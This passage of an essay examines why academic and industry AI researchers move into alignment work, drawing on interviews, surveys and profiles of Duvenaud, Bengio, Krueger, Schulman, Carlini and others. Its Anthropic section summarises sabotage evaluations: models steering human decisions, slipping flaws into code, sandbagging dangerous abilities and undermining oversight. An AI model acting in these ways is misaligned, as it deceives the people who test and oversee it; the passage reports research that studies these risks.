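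#### Academics compared with company researchers

Academics were somewhat more interested in alignment than industry researchers. Of the 40 academics whose answers the team could classify, 32% were interested in alignment or already working on it. This figure should be read with care because it includes all three of the people who were already working on alignment.

Of the 51 people whose answers the team classified, 35 were not interested, 13 were potentially interested and 3 already did the work. If those three are excluded, the published percentages imply that roughly 10 of 37 academics and 3 of the 11 people who worked entirely outside academia were potentially interested, or 27% of each group.

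This calculation counts people who work in both sectors as academics, whereas the team counted them in both, and the 11 may include a few people from research institutes. The group is so small that one more interested person would have raised the figure from 27% to 36%. The interviews don't prove that the sectors were equally interested, but the academic lead could easily be due to three people who had already moved into alignment, so it is not good evidence that academics were more willing to start.

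Selective questioning probably did not create the lead either. Gates's team had a usable answer from 55% of the academics and 46% of everyone else, which is not a large difference. A bigger problem is that the academic group combined students with professors, who have more to lose by changing topic. The interviews showed no clear relationship between age and interest, but age is only a rough measure of how much someone has to lose.

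#### Belief did not predict interest very well

Among researchers who answered both questions, 9 of the 37 who accepted the first argument were potentially interested in working on alignment, compared with 4 of the 13 who never accepted it. If worry about AI were the main reason to do this work, the first group should have been much keener than the second. Gates chose which sceptics to ask, and these 13 may have seemed unusually open-minded. It is still odd that about a third of them would consider research on a problem whose main argument they had not accepted. They may have found it intellectually interesting, or thought that some alignment work would be useful anyway.

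People's expectations of when advanced AI would arrive were a better guide to their interest in alignment. Among people who gave a date, interest was lower among those who gave later dates. None of the people who said only that advanced AI would never arrive expressed interest, although Gates seldom asked whether they were interested. All three people already working on alignment expected advanced AI within 50 years.

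Having heard of the field may matter too. Among those who answered, 37% of people who had heard the term "AI safety" were interested in alignment or working on it, compared with 10% of those who had not. In 2022, about three quarters of the sample had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. People tend to read about subjects they are curious about, so the difference does not mean that telling someone about AI safety would make them want to work on it.

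#### What people said they would need

Almost all of the researchers who were interested in working on alignment said they would need to learn more first, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested tended to say it was not their problem because they had other priorities, skills and positions. Some wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems first. Others felt they were not close enough to the forefront of research to be useful.

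Gates came to think that many people had heard a narrower question than the one intended. They were considering whether their jobs gave them enough freedom to add a project that was close to their existing research and related to alignment as they understood it. That question is about constraints, and it fits Myers's finding that medical researchers seldom applied for grants far from their past work.

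More money or computing power doesn't directly solve a lack of good research questions. A computer vision researcher might have a large grant, plenty of GPUs and a sincere fear of dangerous AI, but no idea what an alignment paper in computer vision would look like. A colleague who suggests a suitable first project might do more to help that researcher move into alignment than another grant would. The same could be true in industry, although a company researcher would also have to convince a manager.

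Thinking that someone should do alignment work is also much easier than doing it. Gates asked some interviewees how they would change their colleagues' attitudes to AI, and 18 of the 41 who answered wanted them to care more about ethics or safety. A researcher can sincerely want that and still think their own specialism is the wrong place to start.

### What happened five months later

In July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported new actions.

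Of the 13 people who had been potentially interested in working on alignment, 11 answered the follow-up, and none of them had taken any new action. Twelve other respondents had taken action, including 7 of the 28 who had said no to working on alignment. The other five had never given a classifiable answer about it.

Chance could explain why none of those 11 people acted. If the 12 who did act had been spread randomly among the 82, the probability of finding none among the 11 would still have been about 15%. The result therefore doesn't show that interest makes people less likely to act, but it is a good reason not to treat "I might work on that" as a forecast, particularly when the person would first have to find a project, funding and time.

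The actions could have been very small. Gates asked for a yes or no, so a person who had mentioned the subject to a student could give the same answer as one who had started an alignment project. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else. The field was changing quickly in 2022, so some people might have changed their minds anyway.

Gates was not a neutral questioner. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), which introduced the first 11 transcripts, recommends them to people who want to do outreach and compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between the two people affects how open they are. Gates suspected that coming across as friendly and knowing the arguments had helped. Interviewees who liked Gates may have described the conversation more favorably when asked about it later.

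About 60% of people who had not accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had accepted it. Perhaps the sceptics had not thought about the subject before. An effect on beliefs also does not have to mean more worry, since the interview could have helped someone work out why they disagreed.

### Larger surveys of belief

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine learning researchers about the future of AI, surveyed a much larger sample in 2022. It contacted people who had published at the same two conferences, in the same year, as Gates's participants, and 738 replied. They gave probabilities instead of talking through arguments. The median respondent put a 5% chance on the long-run effect of advanced AI being extremely bad, for example human extinction. This figure measures belief, not how much money a respondent would give up to reduce the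 risk.

Two secondary analyses of those 2022 responses reached conflicting conclusions about which sector is more worried about extreme outcomes. One counted the people in each sector who put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome and concluded that industry was more worried than academia. It also found that industry was more worried that humans would be unable to control AI.

Analysts can disagree in this way even if their arithmetic is correct. In an invented example, six of ten company researchers say 5% and the other four say zero, while four of ten academics say 20% and the other six say zero. Industry looks more worried if analysts count answers of 5% or more (60% against 40%), but academia looks more worried if they average the answers (8% against 3%). The result could also depend on how analysts classify people who work in both sectors.

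It isn't clear that a difference in wording or method explains this conflict. For now, the 2022 data do not reliably show which sector was more worried, and Gates's smaller sample showed almost no difference between the two.

The next survey by AI Impacts, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents from a wider range of conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. Different wording could therefore produce a gap of 13 percentage points between academia and industry, which would look like an important finding, so any comparison of the sectors has to use exactly the same question for both.

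UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in industry, academia and government, from more than 90 countries. The team asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and concluded that the researchers, as a group, were not preoccupied with existential threats.

This does not necessarily contradict AI Impacts. A researcher who puts a 5% chance on human extinction may still name surveillance or misinformation first, because those harms are already happening. The neuroscientist whom Gates interviewed fully accepted the alignment argument and still named surveillance. An open question shows which worry comes to mind first, whereas asking for a probability makes people consider an outcome they might never have mentioned. Researchers who worry mainly about present harms might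 move into broader AI safety research, such as work on fairness or misuse, instead of alignment.

In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field described two broad views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent.

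If researchers in one sector are more familiar with these ideas, the two sectors could respond differently to the same news even if they care about the same things. A company researcher who works near an alignment team may pick up the arguments without looking for them, while a professor in a department without one may not. It is equally possible that people who were already worried read the literature because of that worry, in which case teaching the terms to everyone else would do little. Field's single survey of 111 respondents is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

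In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and a strong majority thought that AI safety research should have a higher priority. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it was done before ChatGPT and before most of the field worked with large language models. It also covered opinions about the field as a whole, and a researcher could want the field to spend more on safety while hoping that somebody else would do the work.

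### Surveys of preference

Surveys of career preferences come closer to describing an actual career decision. CSET, which also ran the survey about computing power, asked 254 people with doctorates in AI what they wanted from their careers. That survey, too, predates the current job market, in which a few companies offer very large equity awards. It is also limited because it covers careers in general, and people can choose an employer and a research problem for quite different reasons. A new graduate may prefer a company to a university because of the pay, and then work on advertising, medical images or alignment.

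An intention to move into alignment would be stronger evidence than a preference, but none of these studies measured intention directly. The closest measure is Gates's question about working on alignment, which didn't separate interest from practical obstacles. A researcher who answered "no, I have other priorities" might have thought alignment was unimportant, or might have had doctoral students who depended on a grant for other work.

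Sauermann and Roach's method for measuring how much scientists value publishing would better separate motives from constraints. Professors and company researchers would choose between two hypothetical jobs, one on alignment and one on their current topic, with the same employer, computing power and freedom to publish. The survey would then raise the pay for the current topic until those who had chosen alignment switched. If both groups needed similar raises to switch, any difference in how often they actually move into alignment would more likely be due to different constraints. Asking the same people how likely they think a catastrophe is would help separate fear from curiosity.

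## Professors and students: their accounts of why they moved

Most people explain a career change only after making it. David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor who led a team at Anthropic, talked about his motives in February 2022, sixteen months before he went there on leave, and again in October 2024, the week he finished. Readers can therefore compare his earlier and later reasons with each other and with what he did.

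### David Duvenaud before the move

Duvenaud was best known for neural ordinary differential equations, a kind of neural network that transforms its input continuously instead of layer by layer. He told Gates in 2022 that his research at the time would improve simulations of things like the weather, and that anyone trying their hardest to build human-level AI would work on something else. He had chosen his niche partly because it was fun and had satisfying problems he could solve without an engineering effort on the scale of DeepMind's or OpenAI's. He liked to work out an idea with a few people and let others put it to use, a preference he called "almost a lifestyle issue". He thought that if he cared only about results, he should be forsaking his family to run massive experiments at a larger organisation.

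When Gates asked what motivated him, Duvenaud said it was probably status first, but warned that people do not see their own motives clearly. He preferred a university to a company because he enjoyed being a minor public figure and did not feel beholden to an explicit hierarchy. He called himself a "hanger-on" in AI safety, drawn largely by the people. Some of them had raised his expectations of what a human life could be like.

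Duvenaud also thought that expensive AI systems might rival human experts in fields such as law within five or ten years, and that everything might change very quickly five or ten years after that, though he allowed that it could easily take a decade or two longer. He worried that humans could then end up like monkeys, with no say over their own future. He was still working mainly on simulation, even though these are roughly the beliefs one would expect to push a researcher into alignment.

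Duvenaud told the podcaster Daniel Filan that he and his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse decided in 2017 to contribute to AI safety, and that each took on doctoral students for it. Duvenaud's CV lists a workshop on aligned AI that he helped organise that year, and a talk as early as January 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival. He estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on safety research by 2022, but he still couldn't point to a concrete contribution and was a little ashamed of that.

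Duvenaud explained to Gates what had gone wrong. A program that learns what people want by watching what they do may conclude that a distracted driver who crashes wanted to crash. Duvenaud and his collaborators would spot a problem like this and show it in a toy example, but by then it seemed too obvious to publish. Almost every time, someone else wrote the same paper and it turned out to be useful. He wished he had finished some of his own.

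Duvenaud was holding back work because it seemed trivial, and a grant or more GPUs would not have solved that problem. Seeming trivial is a greater worry for someone who cares about his standing among other machine learning researchers. His interest in alignment and his wish for status may well have conflicted at the time.

### At Anthropic

Duvenaud joined Anthropic in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and three months after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He discussed the letter on Canadian radio and on the BBC. He described his leave to Filan as the result of a gradual journey and mentioned neither event. Either could have prompted the move, but the offer of a team to lead could have done so just as easily.

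In 2022 he had told Gates that practical research of the kind Anthropic did was ultimately "doomed", because he didn't think it could make AI systems as aligned as people would like, but he also called this research the least unsatisfying approach he could think of. He had made a similar choice when he reluctantly took up deep learning, which he found intellectually unsatisfying, because it worked so well. So it seems unlikely that he went to Anthropic because he expected to solve alignment there.

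Duvenaud's team of five had to help the company keep a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments about testing and safeguards. The team had to find evidence that a model could not be secretly interfering with the tests people ran on it. It began with narrow tests, such as whether a model could coordinate with copies of itself without communicating. This was basically impossible if the copies shared no context and trivial if they shared a lot, so the team could not tell how hard to make the test. The team also did not know how to combine the results of several narrow tests. Duvenaud compared combining them to claiming that a bank robber needs level four in lockpicking and level five in social engineering.

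The team eventually tested whole attacks, with human or automated oversight in place. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Safeguarding the future* lists four kinds:

- Human decision sabotage: the model helps someone work through a large amount of material and tries to steer them towards a bad decision without looking suspicious.
- Code sabotage: the model works as a coding assistant and tries to slip in security flaws over several exchanges.
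- Sandbagging: the model hides a dangerous ability while people are testing for it.
- Undermining oversight: the model tries to manipulate a system that is meant to monitor or evaluate AI.

The researchers used versions of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would attempt things the public versions refuse to do. In the first test, the models used obvious tricks, such as arguing badly for one side of a decision, and people mostly noticed. The team concluded that basic oversight was enough for those models, which are now more than two years old, but probably would not be for much more capable ones.

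A professor would have struggled to do this work from outside the company, because it required unlocked versions of a closed model and the question came from the company's policy. Anthropic may also have helped with the problem of unfinished papers, since the team had a publication date and released the evaluations with a list of their faults. Duvenaud told Filan that this was the first alignment workshop where he had a serious body of technical work to present. Before that, he had been a mainstream academic who the community hoped would lend it legitimacy.

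His decision to join Anthropic is weak evidence of which of his motives mattered most. The job almost certainly brought more pay and better access to models, and he kept his professorship. He had said he would take this sort of job if he cared only about results, so taking it is some evidence that he was concerned about AI. But it also let him work with people he admired, in a field whose status was rising.

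### The return to Toronto

At the end of his leave, Duvenaud told Filan that tenure and an established reputation gave him a lot of freedom, which he wanted to use on problems that nobody had much incentive to study. Alignment research at Anthropic had been small and experimental when he arrived, but many capable people now worked on it. The question of what happens after someone builds aligned AI seemed much more neglected.

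David Duvenaud published a paper on "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 with Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and others. He told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Western states have treated their citizens fairly well for two or three centuries because they needed them. If AI systems can do people's work faster and more reliably, he argued, competition will push companies and governments to stop relying on people. People could then lose their influence over the economy, politics and culture even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

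Wiblin objected that aligned AI advisers would warn people in time. Duvenaud agreed this was the biggest reason for hope, but doubted it would be enough. He said people often see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. He added that a government may not allow its citizens to have AI that would help them organise against the government.

This research needs no unreleased model or team of engineers, and companies have little reason to fund it. Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that most companies' policies don't commit them to preventing harms that happen gradually and legally. The argument assumes that alignment has been largely solved, so the work belongs to the wider field of AI safety. According to MATS's *David Duvenaud*, he now works mainly on how to keep states and institutions aligned with human interests, so his return to university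 took him away from technical alignment.

In the 2022 interview he had already predicted that people who stop being useful will lose their power, and wondered why AI safety researchers didn't talk more about runaway governments, so the topic didn't come from Anthropic. He had worried about it for years and could have written about it earlier, but by 2024 he had more standing in the field and was looking for a new project.

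The status motive from 2022 also persists. His CV lists one item of press coverage from his time at Anthropic, a profile of Geoffrey Hinton, and eleven from January 2025 to June 2026, including seven podcast interviews and opinion pieces in the *Guardian* and the *Economist*. The increase is consistent with his statement that he liked being a public figure. It doesn't prove that he went back for the attention, because company staff may need permission to give interviews and more journalists are interested in the future of humanity than in differential equations. He also told Gates that fields are usually at their best just before they become high-status, which could explain why he left alignment as more people were entering it.

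His return is better evidence of what he wanted than his move to Anthropic, because he gave up more to return: a company salary, a team and direct access to frontier models. On a standard four-year vesting schedule, someone who leaves after sixteen months keeps about a third of their original shares, though Anthropic may have had different terms for professors on leave. But universities rarely extend leave indefinitely, so a deadline to choose between Anthropic and tenure may have prompted his return.

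### Duvenaud's ties to companies

Even as a professor, Duvenaud had plenty of contact with industry, so he knew fairly well what he was turning down when he told Gates that he liked a niche without giant engineering efforts. At the time, he was a visiting researcher at Google Brain in Toronto and had been advising Cohere, which builds language models, for a year. He also advised Radical Ventures, an investor in start-ups. Later in 2022 he co-founded Fable Therapeutics, a drug-design company. His roles at Cohere and Radical Ventures both ended in the month he joined Anthropic.

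After his return, Duvenaud advised Workshop Labs, a start-up that planned to give each customer an AI assistant trained on their own data. The aim was that people replaced at work by their digital copies would at least collect the copies' wages. Thinking Machines, another AI company, later acquired the start-up. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expected Workshop Labs to be good and bad for the world in the same ways as Anthropic, because it would be building almost the same thing as less careful competitors.

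These ties weaken his claim to be studying what nobody else has an incentive to study, since investors were funding a company based on much the same worry. They don't refute it, because a start-up has a reason to build a product that addresses gradual disempowerment, but much less reason to investigate whether its product makes the problem worse.

He also co-directs the AI Safety Foundation and has advised Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, since April 2025.

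### Roger Grosse and the colleagues who left

Grosse is the nearest thing to a control for Duvenaud, because they work in the same department and began safety research together. Both worked extensively with Anthropic's alignment scientists, and Grosse contributed to the sabotage evaluations. Both kept their university posts and now hold chairs at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society. But the account of their 2017 decision is Duvenaud's, and Grosse may remember other reasons. Each may also have moved partly because of the other, which would fit Coburn's finding that collaborators often influence a change of topic.

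Others left the university. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the colleagues who took human-level AI seriously and thought it might be near had all gone to companies. One of them, Jimmy Ba, co-founded xAI, and several former students went to Anthropic, xAI and Google. Duvenaud found that the machine learning researchers who stayed behind were dismissive. He called the process "evaporative cooling", because when the keenest members leave a group, its average enthusiasm falls.

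If he is right, surveys of today's professors miss the most interested ones, and CSET's survey has the same problem. Duvenaud did not think departures fully explained his colleagues' doubts, because he heard the same doubts from philosophers, economists and members of the public. xAI trains frontier models, and believing that powerful AI is close can lead someone to build it just as easily as to study alignment.

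### David Krueger on why the field changed its mind

David Krueger, the Montreal professor who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, thinks most AI researchers who moved into alignment did so because its methods became useful, rather than out of curiosity or fear of extinction. He was always surprised that so few came out of curiosity, since alignment offers the sort of new, fundamental problem that scientists usually love.

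The change began around 2020 with language models such as GPT-3. These models could do far more than they did on request, and getting good work out of them took specialised skill. Companies would pay for a way to make a model reliably do what a user asked. Krueger recalls that within a few years, researchers who had dismissed alignment accepted it as a core technical problem, but still maintained that it posed no threat to human existence.

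Before that, students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. Krueger says he had this conversation half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended, and had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning. The economic model predicts this, because a student loses less than a professor by changing topic. The professors could also have been giving honest career advice, since a thesis on a subject that hiring committees considered silly might have hurt a student's prospects, whatever the adviser thought of the risk.

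In his account, fear came later. Starting in 2021, and more often in 2022, professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had told him they were seriously worried about human extinction and asked what they should do. Some first hinted at the subject to see how others would react.

Krueger's earlier statements fit this story only in part. In April 2023, he was still asking in *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) why many researchers dismissed the risk. On *Current Issues in AI Safety*, a panel chaired by Adam Gleave, Krueger said that the subject had stopped seeming crazy with ChatGPT, which came out at the end of 2022. Perhaps many researchers were worried in private before the subject became respectable in public. It is also easy to remember a change of opinion as happening a year earlier than it did.

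The professors who confided in Krueger were not a random sample, because he was well known for worrying about extinction. He also now has a reason to emphasise growing alarm among experts, because it helps the case of Evitable, the organisation he founded to campaign for an end to the race to build superintelligence. The academics whom Gates interviewed in early 2022 were more willing to accept the risk arguments than to work on alignment.

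Krueger's explanation applies to universities as well as companies. A useful method earns money for a company, and it gives a professor papers, citations and students who can easily find jobs. Duvenaud partly contradicts this explanation, because he was interested in AI safety years before it was useful to anyone. But he produced little until language models were capable enough to test, which is what the explanation would predict.

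### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, also at the University of Montreal, is the best-known example of a senior academic who became afraid of AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in developing deep learning. He had already heard the arguments that AI could be dangerous, but they had not changed his research, and he has named ChatGPT as the trigger. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even a century, but in 2023 he concluded that it might take between a few years and two decades. That spring he signed the letter calling for a pause. He has also said that he feared for his children and grandchild, and that he found it hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous.

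His actions since then match what he said. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. He wanted to protect the work from the commercial pressure it would have faced at a company. He also gave up the scientific directorship of Mila, the large Montreal institute he founded.

Money is unlikely to have motivated Bengio, who could have earned a very high salary at almost any AI company. Status is harder to rule out, because his warnings made him far better known to politicians and the public. But he already had as much prestige as a computer scientist can get, and he risked losing some of it among colleagues who thought he was exaggerating.

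ChatGPT moved some professors toward alignment faster than others. It surprised Bengio as much as it did outsiders, even though he had helped build the technology. Duvenaud already expected rapid progress in early 2022, so he learned less from it. Both work at Canadian universities and fear similar things, but ChatGPT could have triggered Bengio's move and merely been well timed for Duvenaud's.

### Two professors from outside machine learning

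Two other members of Gleave's panel moved into AI safety from law and political science. Neither was a machine learning researcher, so they don't count towards the comparison between universities and companies, but both were unusually frank about how they chose.

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, said she got into the field through "reverse nepotism". Her son, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was thinking about alignment as a graduate student with Stuart Russell. She and her son wrote a paper comparing alignment to incomplete contracts, which don't cover every situation. The topic was close to her earlier work, as she had studied contracts and institutions for many years. After that, she joked, she got invited to "all the cool parties", and by the time of the panel she had worked almost exclusively on AI for six or seven years.

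Robert Trager was a professor of political science in Los Angeles when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at Go in 2016. The match affected both him and his friend Allan Dafoe, who immediately redirected his research to AI. Trager thought the subject just as important but did not follow, because he believed that others knew more and could do more good. Three years later, Dafoe persuaded him to visit Oxford. Trager liked the people there enormously but disagreed with much of what they said about politics, especially the claim that the world needs a technical solution to alignment because it has no solution to world peace. When he realised he disagreed, he decided to join the field.

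In terms of the economic model, the visit raised Trager's estimate of how much good he personally could do, whether or not it changed his estimate of the danger. Surveys that measure only how likely researchers think a catastrophe is would miss this kind of trigger.

Hadfield, Trager and Duvenaud all mentioned how much they enjoyed the company of people in AI safety. Hadfield and Trager were speaking at an event for people who work in the field, so they had a reason to compliment their audience. Still, a professor trying to impress that audience would more naturally have talked about saving the world than about parties, and Duvenaud didn't need to tell an interviewer from the same community that he cared about status.

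### People who chose alignment as students

Krueger came to alignment as a student. In 2012 he was giving up on becoming a professional musician and considering graduate school in any of seven subjects. In *Diary of a doomer*, he writes that he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks out of curiosity. The Future of Life Institute's short profile, *David Krueger*, gives another motive for his going into AI, which was worry about its effects on society, and about extinction in particular.

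His remarks on the panel suggest how both can be true. He had been thinking about threats to human existence for years but believed AI was too far off to matter in his lifetime. He took the course out of curiosity, and it convinced him that powerful AI might be only a couple of decades away. When he started graduate school in 2013, he half expected researchers to have good reasons for ignoring the danger, but they told him they had never thought about it. Around the same time, researchers were combining deep learning with reinforcement learning, which looked to him a lot like the dangerous agents he had read about online. He decided that his mission was to warn the field.

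Krueger gave up little when he was young, since his music career was already ending and he had no research field to leave. His later choices are better evidence of his motives. As a professor at Cambridge, he had no alignment agenda of his own and tried to help his seven doctoral students pursue theirs, according to *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*. Mattila recounts in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that Krueger spent six months helping to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. Krueger later called many methods for studying AI risk "silly". He has since written that he works full-time on Evitable, but the Canadian research funder CIFAR, which awarded him a chair in 2025, still describes technical research as part of his job in its profile *David Krueger*.

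A professor who devotes himself to a campaign gives up much of the time he could spend on papers, which are what universities reward. His choice fits beliefs he had already stated. He has long regarded extinction as a problem of coordination between people, and he told the panel that even perfect alignment would only about halve a risk he put at 70% or 80%. Like Duvenaud, he moved away from technical alignment because he thought it was not enough on its own.

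Victoria Krakovna was a doctoral student at Harvard when she read about AI safety on LessWrong, an online forum, and thought it "seemed like a big deal". She co-founded the Future of Life Institute and helped organise conferences that brought together AI safety researchers and machine learning researchers, two groups that hardly spoke to each other at the time. She then joined DeepMind, where she had worked for seven years by the time of the panel. She has recently worked there on testing whether models have dangerous abilities, such as persuasion or hacking.

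Krakovna set up an institute during her doctorate and later took a well-paid job at DeepMind. Setting up the institute is better evidence of concern, because it took time away from her thesis in a period when Krueger remembers machine learning researchers as very hostile to alignment. She chose alignment at a university and kept working on it when she moved to industry, but a survey taken today would count her among industry researchers.

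Unlike the other two, Hadfield-Menell had an adviser who was one of the few established academics to take alignment seriously, so he didn't have to persuade a sceptical professor to let him work on it. The public account of his choice comes from his mother, who did not say what his motive was.

All three became interested before large language models made alignment useful, when a student who wanted a secure career had good reason to choose another field. Today's students can find advisers, training programmes and well-paid jobs in alignment, so they can choose it for more ordinary reasons, and their motives may be quite different from those of students ten years earlier.

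### What each of them gave up

The table sets out each person's main move or moves. The reasons are those that the person gave, except in Grosse's case.

| Person and move | Stated motive | Constraint | Trigger | Destination | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud, 2023 | To contribute seriously to AI safety | Abandoned papers that seemed too obvious | None named | Anthropic, on leave | Some independence |
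| Duvenaud, 2024 | To study neglected problems | Narrow scope of company safety policies | End of leave, more people in alignment | Toronto | Company pay, a team, access to models |
| Grosse, 2017 | To contribute to AI safety (Duvenaud's account) | None named | Joint decision with Duvenaud | Toronto, later also Anthropic | Time for other research |
| Bengio, 2023 | Fear for humanity and his family | Commercial pressure | ChatGPT | LawZero | Scientific directorship of Mila |
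| Krueger, 2013 | Fear of extinction, some curiosity | Few researchers took the risk seriously | Hinton's course, progress in deep learning | Doctorate in Montreal | Very little |
| Krakovna, early 2010s | Importance of the problem | Little contact between safety and machine learning | Reading LessWrong | Future of Life Institute, then DeepMind | Time for her thesis |

The three professors could begin alignment work without resigning from their universities. They started with a student, a workshop or a period of leave, and any larger sacrifices came later. Their later choices are therefore better evidence of their motives than their first steps. Duvenaud left a frontier developer for a less fashionable topic, Bengio built a new organisation, and Krueger put campaigning ahead of papers.

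The table leaves out people who started moving into alignment and then gave up, because nobody interviews them about their motives. Duvenaud was nearly one of them in 2022. He had spent hundreds of hours on AI safety and sincerely believed that it mattered, but he had almost nothing to show for it. If he had stayed with differential equations, he would probably look like a professor who had never been interested in safety.

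## Industry researchers: their accounts of why they moved

Company researchers have less reason than professors to publicly explain a move into alignment. Outsiders may never notice when someone transfers to an alignment team within the same company, whereas someone who resigns from a famous company often posts a statement that reporters quote. Most public accounts therefore come from people who changed employers, many of whom had already worked on AI safety for years. Their accounts can explain why they left one company or chose another, but not necessarily why they first took up alignment.

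### Alex Irpan's transfer inside Google

Alex Irpan moved from robotics to AI safety at Google in 2024. Robotics research makes AI systems more capable, so he was moving from capabilities work. He later worked with Alex Turner and others at Google DeepMind on alignment research about models that praise whatever a user believes.

Irpan (2024) wrote that he had thought about switching three years earlier. Then his team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, an annual puzzle competition whose winners have to write the next year's puzzles. He spent all of 2022 writing them. A video game and recovering from the writing took up much of his 2023.

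He wrote that he left robotics altogether, instead of changing topic within it, partly because he was "just curious to see if I can". He had always liked a comic strip that says it takes seven years to master something, so a person who lives to 88 has time to master up to 11 things. He also believed he had enough of a safety net to be all right if he failed.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of those three years. The release may have strengthened his interest, but he already had the idea before then. A lack of free time held him back, and the economic model does not include that factor.

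His curiosity better explains why he was ready to leave robotics than why he chose safety over another new field. It is also hard to tell from the transfer how much he would have given up to work on safety, because he presumably kept his salary and shares and lost mainly the standing and skills he had built up in robotics.

### John Schulman

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, is probably the best-known company researcher to name alignment as his reason for changing jobs. When he left for Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote on X that he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, quotes him as saying he also wanted new perspectives and colleagues deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most.

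Schulman had already moved into alignment by then, so his August statement explains only his later move to Anthropic. He had co-led OpenAI's post-training team, which refined the models behind ChatGPT. In May 2024, The Verge reported that he would take over the responsibilities of Jan Leike, OpenAI's departing head of alignment. In June, OpenAI described him as its head of alignment science, according to Geo News' *OpenAI co-founder exits ChatGPT maker to join rival Anthropic*. He may have worked on alignment earlier, but his clearest step into it was within OpenAI and followed a vacancy, as the economic model predicts for company staff.

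Moving into alignment was also a small change for researchers on post-training teams. These teams often use people's ratings to make a model more helpful, and alignment researchers study what goes wrong when they do. Krueger thinks most researchers came to alignment because its methods became useful. This explanation fits Schulman better than Duvenaud, since Schulman's team put such methods into a product.

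Schulman said that lack of support was not why he was leaving OpenAI, and that its leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. Leike had said nearly the opposite three months earlier. Their accounts may differ because OpenAI gave alignment more support after Leike's public criticism, or because Schulman, as a co-founder, could get resources more easily. Schulman also had reason to be polite, because OpenAI was the only place he had worked since finishing his doctorate in 2016, according to NBC DFW.

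After five months at Anthropic, he left for a new company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Goldman could not find out why he left or what he would do at the new company. Five months seems short if he mainly wanted to concentrate on alignment, though he may have expected to continue that work at Murati's company with more control over it. He may have cared as much about doing hands-on work with people he liked as about the topic.

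Schulman probably gave up few OpenAI shares, because any he received before August 2020 would have vested on a standard four-year schedule. He may have given up all his Anthropic shares, since he left after five months. But people who join a start-up early usually get shares in it, so he could have replaced a large stake in Anthropic with a large stake in his next company.

### Nicholas Carlini

Nicholas Carlini described his options in unusual detail when he moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025. He works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can make AI systems fail or leak private data. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that he would continue this research at Anthropic and work on "safety and security". His field is part of AI safety research and overlaps with alignment where hostile inputs make a model act against its designers' intentions.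 Because he kept working on the same problems, the move does not count as a first move into alignment.

Carlini joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, after his doctorate in 2018 and considered it a dream job. After Google merged Brain into DeepMind, getting papers approved became much harder. He thought research on security flaws should be public by default, and that scientists should write papers without promotional language or legalistic hedging. He said DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules. He said his criticism did not apply to his colleagues or immediate managers.

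He then spent several months choosing between joining Anthropic, starting a security non-profit, for which he had several interested funders, and applying for a university post, which he considered only briefly. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of frontier models before their release. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising others on it. And he could leave Anthropic after two months without harming anyone but himself, whereas a non-profit or a university would need him for at least two or three years.

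Carlini's account comes closer than most to the evidence Stern used, the job offers that each biologist turned down. A university or his own non-profit would have let him publish freely, but he also wanted to work on models before their release. Before accepting Anthropic's offer, he spent more than twenty hours talking to its staff, from co-founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they shared his views on publishing security research. He admitted that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances.

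He did not mention pay in his account. Anthropic probably offered more than a university or a new non-profit could, so money might have influenced his decision. He also did not say he moved out of fear that superhuman AI was close. He doubted that fully general AI would arrive within two or three years, though he thought everyone should be very uncertain about this. He committed to Anthropic for only one year.

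One might expect Carlini's complaint about publication review from a professor. Roach and Sauermann found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared less about publishing on average, but Carlini cared enough about it to leave a job he had once loved. He seems to differ from Duvenaud mainly in how he likes to work. Duvenaud preferred to leave implementation to others, while Carlini thought many of his own papers were compelling because he had implemented the ideas well himself. Even if both men are equally worried about AI, Duvenaud's way of working suits a university and Carlini's suits a well-equipped company.

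### People who were already working on safety

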